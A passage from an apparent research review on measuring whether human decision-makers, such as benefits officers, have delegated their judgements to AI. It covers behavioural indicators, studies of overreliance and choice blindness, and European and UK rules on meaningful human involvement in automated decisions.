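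People may therefore prefer vagueness before a decision as well as after it. A manager might set a claims system to "control costs" because he doesn't want to write "refuse more sick people". But the 15% figure is harsh because it counts anyone who set the dial even slightly away from accuracy as a cheat. People who wrote their instructions in ordinary language, which also allows vagueness, asked for cheating about as often as those who had to spell out each number. They also didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. So the experiments show that some ways of handing over a task encourage dishonesty, but they don't show that vague sentences are a sign of it.

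### People who avoid decisions

Some people prefer to avoid making decisions, whether or not an AI is available. Psychologists call this buck-passing and measure it with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave such a questionnaire to 810 volunteers, who also judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could click once to see ChatGPT's verdict and again to see its explanation.

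People with high buck-passing scores looked at the verdict for 33% of statements, and people with low scores for 25%. The link weakened once the researchers allowed for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). Among people who opened explanations, each extra point on the 12-point scale went with 0.4 seconds less spent on them, or about five seconds between the lowest and highest possible scores. The average was 14 seconds. High scorers also said they had relied on the AI more. These differences are modest, and the questionnaire scores explained less than 1% of the variation in whether people looked at a verdict.

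Mei and colleagues recorded clicks, times and self-reports, but not how people described their decisions. Their results still suggest a complication for studies of language. An officer who dislikes deciding may say "it was felt that" about all decisions, even those that don't involve the AI, and may also rely on the AI more than her colleagues do. Vague speakers would then delegate more on average, but a vague sentence about one claim would not show whether the officer had delegated the decision on that claim. Comparing her explanation with how she usually talks would help, unless she delegates nearly everything.

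The experiment also gave people an easy way to credit the AI. After seeing its verdict, they could click "Use the AI decision" instead of choosing "fact" or "myth" themselves. They hardly ever did, yet their answers matched the AI's on 83% of the statements where they had looked at its verdict, compared with 67% where they hadn't. When the AI was wrong, they were right 23% of the time if they had looked and 57% if they hadn't. People may have looked when they were already unsure, so the verdict may not explain the whole gap, and the button may simply have been unappealing. But some people probably took the AI's answer and recorded it as their own, even though they had nothing to lose by crediting the AI.

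### How lawyers explained invented citations

Most workplace explanations go unrecorded, but courts demand an explanation when something has gone wrong. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, said in an affidavit that he had relied on a source that "has revealed itself to be unreliable", and that he hadn't known its content could be false. He also accepted fault for not confirming the cases.

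The affidavit is explicit about who used ChatGPT, so it would not count as vague under the coding scheme. Its most misleading word is the harmless-sounding "supplement". Schwartz wrote that he had consulted ChatGPT to supplement his research. The judge, who fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, found that this gave a false impression, because ChatGPT had been the only source of his substantive arguments. A reader who relied on the wording would have classed his use of ChatGPT as consultation, when it was much closer to delegation. The judge could tell because he had questioned Schwartz and seen other evidence.

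Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, said he had had no reason to doubt Schwartz's research. His account follows the same pattern, with a person in place of the chatbot. Lawyers, managers and ministers all sign work that others have prepared, and they had ways of describing this long before AI.

Both men wrote after the other side and the judge had failed to find the cases, and both faced penalties that depended partly on whether they had acted in bad faith. Saying they didn't know a chatbot could invent cases was a natural defence to that charge, whether or not it was true. There is also no comparison group, because a lawyer who never checked a chatbot's citations but happened to get real ones would have had nothing to explain.

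### Why officers who judge claims also sound vague

Official letters are impersonal by convention. Many departments issue templates that begin "The Department has decided", and an officer who changed this to "I have decided" might be reprimanded. Suppose officers delegate 20% of claims, and that letters name nobody for 95% of the delegated claims and 90% of the claims officers judge themselves. A letter that names nobody then raises the probability of delegation only from 20% to 21%. If officers explained the same claims in conversation and named nobody for 60% of the delegated claims and 30% of the others, a vague answer would raise the probability to 33%. Researchers should therefore prefer ordinary speech to official letters, although a colleague's casual question is hard to standardise and officers soon stop speaking casually in a formal interview.

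Some languages also make it easier than others to leave out the person who acts. A Spanish official can write "se denegó la solicitud" ("the application was refused") without sounding evasive, and Japanese speakers routinely drop the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear. Researchers using a coding scheme designed for English would count more "nobody" answers in a Japanese office even if its staff judged every case. The same problem arises within one office when officers write in a second language and keep to safe, impersonal phrases.

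Legal advice can make the wording more or less vague about who decided. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit may tell officers to write "the Department determined", so that no individual becomes the target. Where the rules require a person to decide, the lawyer may give every officer the sentence "I have personally reviewed this claim". Once that sentence is in the template, officers who only sign send it as often as those who review the claim, so the wording no longer distinguishes them.

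How an officer describes a decision can also depend on how it turned out. An officer who said "I refused it" in March may say "the system had it down as a refusal" in June, after a tribunal has criticised the decision. She need not be lying, since she may remember the recommendation more vividly once it has turned out to be wrong. An explanation is therefore more useful if someone records it before the result is known, and a department should not compare officers whose decisions went wrong with officers whose decisions were never challenged.

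### First-person reasons without a decision

Clear first-person language can be just as misleading. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3 wrote personal texts such as postcards. Participants didn't regard themselves as the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they tended not to declare publicly that an AI had written it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. The studies looked at who wrote personal texts, which is different from who made a decision such as refusing benefits. Still, the gap between what participants felt and what they declared is a reason to doubt that "I" in a signed letter is strong evidence that the signer made the decision.

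People can also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

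Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers also counted any detection that emerged in later interviews. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. The researchers call this choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Johansson said the interviews confirmed that participants hadn't noticed the swaps and weren't just afraid to mention them.

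Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which photographs had been swapped. They agreed closely, but found no difference between the reasons people gave for photographs they had chosen and for those swapped in. So even raters who agree may be unable to tell a real account of a choice from an invented one. Confidence is no better a guide, since even Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot made people more confident.

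The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports an experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and sampled it again while explaining their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

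Unlike the participants, who had made a choice but defended a different one, the benefits officer may have made none. The participants were also judging matters of taste, where almost any reason will do, while her reasons can be checked against the claim's documents. A department could test how much this protects against the effect by showing officers claims they closed a month earlier, with a few of the recorded decisions reversed. It would ask them to explain each decision and tell them about the reversals afterwards. If they defended the reversed decisions as fluently as the real ones, their explanations of ordinary claims would deserve little weight.

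Noticing the reversals wouldn't prove that the officers had judged the claims, since an officer might simply remember what she signed. An officer who signed without reading the file can also open it when the auditor calls, read it properly for the first time, and give a sound explanation in her own words of why the applicant didn't qualify. Her answer would show that she can judge the claim now, but not whether she did so before she signed, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

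## Do several indicators together do better than one?

Several weak signs can together be good evidence of delegation, provided they give wrong results for different decisions. Suppose officers delegate 200 of 1,000 decisions, and the department treats quick signing as a sign of delegation. Officers sign quickly on 80% of the decisions they delegate (the sign's sensitivity) and 20% of those they make themselves (its false-alarm rate). The department flags 160 delegated decisions and 160 that officers made themselves, so half of its flags are correct.

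The department could add copied wording as another sign. The table assumes that copying has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as speed.

| Rule for flagging a decision | Delegated decisions flagged | Judged decisions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Quick and copied, if the signs are independent | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Quick and copied, if copying repeats speed on half of decisions | 144 | 96 | 60% |
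| Quick and copied, if copying always repeats speed | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Quick or copied, if the signs are independent | 192 | 288 | 40% |

Independence has a narrow meaning here. Speed and copying will tend to coincide overall, because delegation makes both more common. They are independent in the relevant sense if, among the decisions that officers judge, copying is no more common on quick ones than on slow ones, and the same holds among the decisions they delegate. The department can then multiply the odds:

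odds of delegation = odds beforehand × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate) for each sign present.

The odds start at 1 to 4. Each sign multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so quick signing brings them to 1 to 1, and adding copied wording brings them to 4 to 1. If the officer signs quickly but writes her own reasons, the missing sign multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = ¼, which returns them to their starting value of 1 to 4.

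If the department requires both signs, however, it misses 72 of the 200 delegated decisions. If officers delegated only 2% of decisions, only about a quarter of the decisions flagged by both signs would have been delegated.

### Why speed, checking and copying overlap

An officer who opens no documents will usually finish sooner, and pasting a paragraph is faster than writing one. A department that records unopened documents, pasted text and short decision times may therefore be measuring one fact, that the officer finished quickly, in three ways.

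The indicators also give false alarms in some of the same cases. An experienced officer who recognises a qualifying condition at once may open no further documents and keep the AI's paragraph. She shows all three signs even though she has judged the claim. A heavy workload can have the same effect on an officer who still reads the essential letter in every file.

Adding up points for each indicator makes this problem worse. If the department gives one point each for agreement, speed, lack of checking, copied wording and vague language, the experienced officer scores at least four out of five. A colleague who clicks on every document without reading it, leaves the file open during a phone call and then rewords the AI's reasons might score only one, even though he left the decision to the AI.

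The department can reduce the overlap by comparing claims of similar difficulty, or by choosing signs with different weaknesses. For example, an officer's typing speed has little to do with whether she overrides the system more often after an unannounced update makes it less accurate. But how much any combination improves on a single sign depends on how often the signs fail together, which the department has to measure.

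### Five patterns in the logs

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of such signs. Its 77 participants did three kinds of task with a chatbot set up to give false information and defend it when challenged. They ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Each exercise had a 15-minute limit.

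For the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of seeded errors left in the participant's final text. For the survival quiz, it was how much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

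They cut each log into overlapping segments of between 10 and 60 seconds and used software to group similar segments. This produced 154 clusters of behaviour. They kept 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in two separate parts of the data, and 18 of these had notably high or low scores. From the clusters, they identified five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
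|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with editing |
| Reading the task early | Summary and trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page near the start, with pauses |
| Returning to the AI's answer | Quiz | Switched pages 3–4 times in ten seconds, once for each item ranked | Read the answer, then ranked several items |
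| Moving around the text | Summary | Scrolled fast, then copied or pasted a long passage | Made small edits at particular places |
| Hesitating before a question | Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

Participants' accounts support parts of this interpretation. One person with low overreliance said they had an idea of what to write before adapting the chatbot's text, and several with high overreliance said they asked the chatbot for a ranking and mostly kept it. However, the researchers coded these accounts using categories based on the patterns they had already found, so the accounts weren't an independent check.

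### How much the patterns prove

Liu and colleagues gave every segment the participant's score for the whole task. If someone read carefully for fourteen minutes and then pasted in a false admission price in the last minute, every minute received the same score. The patterns may therefore describe the kind of person who keeps errors, but they can't show when that person accepted one. This matters because the researchers hope eventually to detect overreliance as it happens.

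Neighbouring segments also overlapped almost completely. If a new one-minute segment starts every second, a 15-minute log contains 841 of them, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. If the statistical tests counted segments as separate observations, as the description suggests, data from a few people could make a difference look far more certain than it was. The hesitation pattern came from nine people, and the rapid switching between pages came from seven.

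The filter that reduced 154 clusters to 54 was also weak. It required that a cluster's scores show no statistically significant difference between the two parts of the data, but a test can miss a real difference when it has too little data. The researchers added a better requirement, that the two averages differ by less than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, behaviour unrelated to overreliance would often pass, because its scores would be close to the overall average in both parts. Of the 54 clusters, 36 had scores that didn't clearly differ from everyone else's.

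The other 18 are more than the two or three that chance would produce if the tests were sound and independent. But the researchers analysed the same sessions at six segment lengths, so several of the 18 could reflect the same habit.

Some participant counts also differ between the summary table and the text. The count for copying and pasting is 32 in the table and 36 in the text, for early reading in the trip task it is 13 and 11, and for moving around the text it is 34 and 36. For returning to the chatbot's answer, the table lists 25 people, while the text lists groups of seven and 17. These discrepancies are small and don't reverse any finding, but they matter more when a pattern is based on so few people.

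The result for copying may be partly circular. In the trip task, someone who pasted six paragraphs had more chances to include a seeded error than someone who pasted one, even if both read equally carefully. Measuring the share of pasted errors that each person left in would help separate carelessness from the amount of text pasted.

The study doesn't show whether the five patterns work better together than alone. Each task produced only two of them, and the researchers didn't test whether people who showed both were more overreliant than people who showed one. They say they had too little data to build a predictive model, and they list time pressure, motivation and expertise among the other possible causes of the behaviour.

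### Overreliance without delegation

The hesitation pattern is an example of overreliance that may not be delegation. Participants paused, typed and deleted questions, and asked the chatbot things such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One said he discussed his disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". He relied on a wrong answer, but his own judgement played a part in the decision, as the weighing officer's does.

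The quiz score can also miss delegation. Suppose the chatbot's ranking puts items an average of six places from their correct positions. Working alone, one participant is off by an average of two places and another by five, and both then copy the chatbot's ranking exactly. The first participant's ranking gets worse by four places and the second's by only one, so their overreliance scores differ greatly although both delegated the whole ranking.

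### How much combining signs has gained

In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining behavioural signs improves predictions, though not predictions of delegation. They asked 62 people to write an announcement or a roommate advertisement with a chatbot. After submitting the text, participants answered multiple-choice questions about it and recognised 881 of 1,187 statements (74%), so they had submitted many details they couldn't identify minutes later.

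The researchers tried to predict from the logs which statements each person would recognise. They report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen recognised statement higher than a randomly chosen missed one. Guessing would give 50%. They tested each model on people left out of its training data, to make sure it hadn't just learned individual habits.

| Information used | AUROC |
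|---|---|
| Ordinary counts, such as time on screen, clicks, copying and editing | 62.3% |
| The statement and its context, with no behaviour | 65.0% |
| Sequences such as revisiting a statement or checking its source before editing | 74.7% |
| Pointer movements near the statement | 77.9% |
| The timeline of activity | 78.0% |
| The last three combined | 81.2% |

Combining the three detailed kinds of evidence improved the result by about three points over the best one alone. Removing any one of them lowered the result by between 0.7 and 2.1 points, so they evidently overlapped a great deal. The time a statement was visible also correlated with how actively the person worked with it, at 0.61.

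The ordinary counts are closest to what an office log usually holds. By this measure they did slightly worse than a model that ignored behaviour, though they did slightly better on the study's other three measures. The larger improvement came from following a statement from the chat into the draft and through later edits. When the researchers linked behaviour only to the statement's place in the final draft, the combined model's score fell from 81.2% to 72.9%.

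Copying was a poor sign of inattention. People recognised 73.7% of the statements they had taken from the chatbot word for word and 74.5% of those that entered the draft in different words. Later editing was a better sign. People recognised 67.7% of the adopted statements they never edited and 79.4% of those they revised repeatedly.

Combining reported confidence with behaviour may work better than combining two kinds of behaviour. Participants were right on 92% of the questions where they reported the highest confidence and 10% of those where they reported the lowest. But they reported high confidence in a third of their wrong answers, and in those cases they had, on average, checked sources before editing less often and returned to the statement less. The researchers compared 40 such features and found five clear differences. Chance alone might have produced about two, so this result needs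 repeating.

Even the combined model would be a weak basis for accusing anyone. Its published scores imply that only about half of the statements it flagged as missed had actually been missed. An AI model also wrote and checked the questions, and no human independently validated them. And the signing officer might decide to sign whatever the system recommended, then read the refusal letter and remember every line.

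### Intentions and traces of control

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati had 56 participants, mostly computer science students, each answer seven questions about short videos. After inspecting an answer presented as an AI's, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then chose whether, if they needed a similar video summarised, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully.

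Over 392 trials, participants chose full delegation in 12.2%, checking in 58.7% and rejection in 29.1%. In the 217 trials where they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they still chose to keep control in 172 (79.3%), choosing to check the output in 146 and to reject the AI's help in 26.

In these results, high trust was a sensitive but unreliable sign of full delegation. It accompanied 45 of the 48 choices to delegate fully, a sensitivity of 94%, but also 172 of the other 344 choices, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Someone who treated high trust as a sign of intended delegation would be right only 21% of the time.

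Participants chose what they would do in a future task, and promising to check took no effort. They had also watched the video and answered the question themselves before they saw the AI's answer, so they couldn't have delegated that judgement. An officer with forty claims waiting might promise to check and then not do it.

One exploratory result suggests why measuring trust alone could miss a change in behaviour. The odds that participants chose a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each task, although their trust showed no matching trend. At that rate, the odds would roughly triple between the first task and the seventh. The estimate is uncertain, however, and the rise could reflect practice, growing comfort with the AI or tiredness.

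Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people do during a task as a trace with three parts. Scope is how much of the work the person hands over and how important that part is. Oversight is the checking and revising she does afterwards. Recovery is whether she notices a problem, takes back control and corrects the result. Time pressure, the AI's perceived competence and the stakes would be recorded separately, because they may influence delegation but aren't part of it.

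For example, one benefits officer might let the AI assess an entire claim, notice that it has misread a walking distance, and decide the claim herself. Another might use the AI only to summarise a medical letter but never open the letter. The trace would record the first case as a broad handover with recovery and the second as a narrow handover without inspection. The researchers argue that a broad handover with timely recovery may involve better oversight than a narrow one without inspection.

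They have not yet built or validated the trace, and it would be harder to use for tacit delegation. If the system recommends an outcome on every claim, the software may record the same scope for an officer who only signs as for one who weighs the recommendation. When the AI is right, an officer has nothing to recover from, so a record without recoveries could mean that she never checks or that she found no mistakes. Seeded errors would help distinguish these cases.

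### Measuring delegation and not haste

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether several measures capture the same thing. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by more than one method, and comparing the results. Measures of the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) more than they agree with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

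A department could combine speed, checking and copied wording into a log score for each officer, then compare it with other measures. A correlation of 0 would mean that two measures are unrelated in a straight-line sense, and 1 that they rise together perfectly. The table gives two invented sets of results:

| Measure compared with the log score | If the score mainly captures delegation | If it mainly captures haste |
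|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors missed, allowing for the officer's skill | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pace on claims with no AI recommendation | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Number of claims waiting | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Years of experience | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the score is more closely related to how fast an officer works without the AI than to whether she catches its errors, so it would be a poor measure of delegation even if its parts agreed closely. Part of the 0.70 could also arise because both measures come from the same computer log, where idle time, for instance, would distort both in the same way.

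The correlation with workload needn't be zero, because overwork may cause officers to delegate. A department could test this by randomly giving some officers fewer claims for a few weeks. If those officers spent longer on each claim but missed just as many seeded errors, the log score would be responding to workload rather than delegation.

Noisy measures make correlations look weaker than they are. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together, where a measure's reliability is roughly how well it would correlate with a repeat of itself. If the log score has a reliability of 0.6, the seeded-error test has 0.5, and their observed correlation is 0.42, the corrected figure is

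0.42 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.77.

An observed correlation of 0.42 might therefore understate a strong relationship, because a test with few seeded errors is imprecise. The department should correct the correlations with haste and workload in the same way before comparing them.

Researchers have begun this work with questionnaires. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, surveyed 382 American undergraduates and found that critically evaluating AI text and depending on it were distinct factors. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, recommends keeping reliance, trust and dependency separate, since a trust score alone can't establish good judgement. But self-report scales share a method and, as Raees and Papangelis point out, don't necessarily capture how people actually rely on AI.

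### The validation study still missing

None of these studies compares a combination of behavioural signs with a direct test of delegation. To make that comparison, researchers would need to study officers doing their ordinary work in several offices. For a few months, the researchers would record agreement, checking, speed and wording on ordinary claims, and sample officers' explanations of their decisions. They would also add closed claims with right and wrong recommendations, as in the test with seeded errors.

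Researchers would have to separately measure other explanations for apparent delegation, such as workload and weak skills. Giving officers some claims without a recommendation would show how fast and how accurately each works alone. The researchers would get workloads from office records and randomly vary the number of claims per officer to help show the effect of workload. To avoid mistaking weak skills for delegation, they would compare each officer's response to deliberately planted errors with her unaided accuracy on similar claims.

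Anyone combining the signs should set the formula using one group of officers, then test it on officers in a different office, since it might only fit the first group's habits. They should also compare the combination with the best single sign and with a prediction based only on the type of claim, a check suggested by the poor result for ordinary counts in *TraceMind*. A combination that barely beats speed alone may not be worth the extra monitoring.

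The study would have to be large. With 100 officers, an observed correlation of 0.50 between the log score and the seeded-error test would be compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 400 officers, the range would be about 0.42 to 0.57. Researchers could reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.50 with delegation from one of 0.35 with haste only in the larger study.

Such a study would validate the signs as measures of officers' habits. Validating them for single decisions is harder, because noticing a seeded error changes an officer's speed, checking and wording on that claim.

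### One decision and a rate for a group

A sign that is often wrong about single decisions can still give a good estimate for a large group. If the department knows how often the sign errs in each direction, it can correct for this:

rate of delegation = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

In the opening example, quick signing flagged 320 of 1,000 decisions, so the estimated share of delegated decisions is (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20. This is the correct rate, although half of the flags were wrong. With 1,000 independent decisions, the margin of error is about five percentage points. For one officer with 100 decisions it is about 15 points, so an estimate of 20% means she might have delegated anywhere from 5% to 35% of them.

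These margins assume the error rates are exactly right. If the false-alarm rate were really 30%, because this office handled more easy claims than the office that tested the sign, the same 320 flags would imply officers delegated only 4% of decisions. Collecting more claims wouldn't correct that mistake. Changes over time are somewhat safer to interpret. If the error rates stay the same and the share of flagged decisions rises from 32% to 38%, delegation has risen by 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or ten percentage points.

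An applicant who has lost her allowance wants to know who decided her own claim. If the refusal shows both independent signs from the opening example, the officer probably delegated it. But officers made 32 of the 160 such decisions in the example themselves.

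## What happens when regulators, courts and employers use these indicators?

An applicant who has lost her allowance may have different rights depending on whether the officer or the system decided her claim. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. It must also provide safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, these must include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

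These rules don't apply if a person makes the decision, so an organisation might try to avoid them by having an employee sign. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes the risk that people will rubber-stamp an AI's output if nominal involvement is enough to escape Article 22. European data protection authorities therefore require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. They add that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", in guidelines quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). If the benefits officer signs whatever the system recommends, her department may still be making solely automated decisions.

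### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, where one company ran the automated step and another made the final choice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely each person is to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

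The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. Such scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The court wanted to close a loophole, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would generally be unable to. A government letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, interprets the ruling as applying even when a human makes the final decision.

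The evidence about the banks was an agreement rate. According to the German court that referred the dispute, a low score led them to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on that court's description. An agreement rate doesn't show how many of these applicants the banks would have refused without seeing the score. The CJEU didn't need to know this, because the question before it already assumed that lenders drew strongly on the score.

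A loan officer who studies an application but gives the score great weight hasn't delegated the decision, but the score may still play a determining role. A regulator could therefore find that a decision was automated without showing that anyone had stopped using their own judgement. It is less clear how far the ruling applies to a benefits department that runs its own system, since the court's concern about missing explanations arose because the agency and the bank were separate.

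### What regulators look for

The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and it makes such decisions easier to use lawfully. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data, so whether a decision counts as solely automated still matters a great deal for disability claims.

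In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from March 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO, says the person involved should review every decision before it takes effect, be able to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in 2026.

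The ICO's criteria don't include a minimum review time or an expected override rate. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. In a real case, an auditor would need to find out whether the manager had actually reviewed the data.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a hiring manager was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrated on "green" candidates and only glanced at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked to make each one.

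The manager's average review time or checking rate could look adequate because the manager paid attention to green candidates, even though a wrongful rejection would be among the red ones. The ICO says it frequently saw evidence of this kind but doesn't give the number of employers or a rate, so its findings show that nominal review happens, but not how common it is.

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pays more attention to working conditions. In its draft guidance, it tells organisations to ask how long reviewers have, how many cases they handle each day, whether they could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they can overrule the system in practice. For example, a manager might notice that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but never have learned how to correct the system. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on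 meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the authority also suggested counting how often reviewers reject the output and testing them with planted errors, which it called "mystery shopping". It published its final guidance in July 2025 and again warned that time constraints can affect the outcome in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making are narrower. They require the person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The table compares the three sets of criteria.

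| Sign | ICO draft | Dutch draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time or workload | Only that review comes before the decision takes effect | Yes, with no fixed minimum | Not named |
| Authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes, including obstacles in practice | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rate of overrides | Not named | Yes, with rejections counted | Not named |
| Planted errors | Not named | Yes | Not named |

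Authority and competence show only what a person could do. The signing officer may have twenty years' experience and full power to overrule the system and still sign every recommendation unread. The Dutch draft comes closest to testing what she does, but its statement that less time makes intervention less meaningful is too simple, because a competent officer can settle an easy claim quickly.

A brochure from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre, recommends tracking how often and why reviewers accept the AI's output, and flagging those who routinely agree. If the system is right 98% of the time, good reviewers will routinely agree with it too, so this would flag them along with inattentive ones.

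Regulators can act without proving that a particular employee delegated a decision, because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. According to a Dutch government document, the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) was concerned that human intervention after automated selection at the national tax authority (Belastingdienst) was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority hadn't yet been able to show that it was. It asked the tax authority for a plan by 1 December 2025. Having to demonstrate compliance gives departments a strong reason to keep logs of review, but also a reason to make those logs look good.

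### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This applies whether the system decides or only recommends, so a department can't avoid it by having somebody sign off on the decision. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output and override it. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

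Laux criticised the Commission's original proposal for giving little guidance on what makes oversight effective or which qualifications overseers need. The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is especially hard to audit. An officer can attend a course on the bias, describe it correctly and still follow the next wrong recommendation, much as many of Manzey's students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

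Article 14 will not bind most departments for some time. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Proposals to monitor the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and propose measuring how well people are doing it. Some of their measures resemble the indicators a benefits office could take from its logs:

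- Review time. The department would look for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated.
- Overrides. It would check whether a reviewer disagrees less often as time passes or cases get harder.
- Requests for evidence. It would track whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise.
- Planted errors. It would insert known mistakes and respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or more training.

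Most of these measures compare an officer's behaviour with her own past behaviour or her behaviour on other cases, which avoids a fixed standard such as one minute per claim. But trends are still ambiguous, because she may become faster by learning which documents matter, and may disagree with the AI less often because an update has improved it. Spending no longer on hard claims than on easy ones is better evidence that she has handed over the decision, provided that the department can tell which claims are hard without relying on her or the AI.

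The paper calls missed planted errors "direct evidence of degraded judgement". That is too strong for a single miss, because attentive officers also miss some errors. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research for most of its proposals, but its measure of evidence-seeking is new. The paper doesn't test whether the measures together identify people who have stopped judging cases.

Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. For example, a record meant to show when an officer needs a break could be used in her appraisal. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

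### Meeting the target without judging the case

A person who has left the decision to the AI can satisfy any of these indicators. The table separates documented behaviour from predictions of how officers would respond.

| Requirement | Way to satisfy it without judging | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least a minute on each claim | Leave the claim open and answer email | Predicted |
| Open the medical evidence | Open it and close it unread | Predicted as a tactic; some of Manzey's students looked at every necessary reading without taking it in |
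| Override 5% of recommendations | Reverse a few claims where nobody will complain | Predicted |
| Write the reasons in your own words | Ask a second chatbot to reword them | Predicted |
| Sign a statement of responsibility | Sign it with everything else | The lawyer who signed the brief in Mata v. Avianca relied on a colleague's research |
| Confirm every rejection by hand | Glance at the score and click | Documented by the ICO in recruitment |

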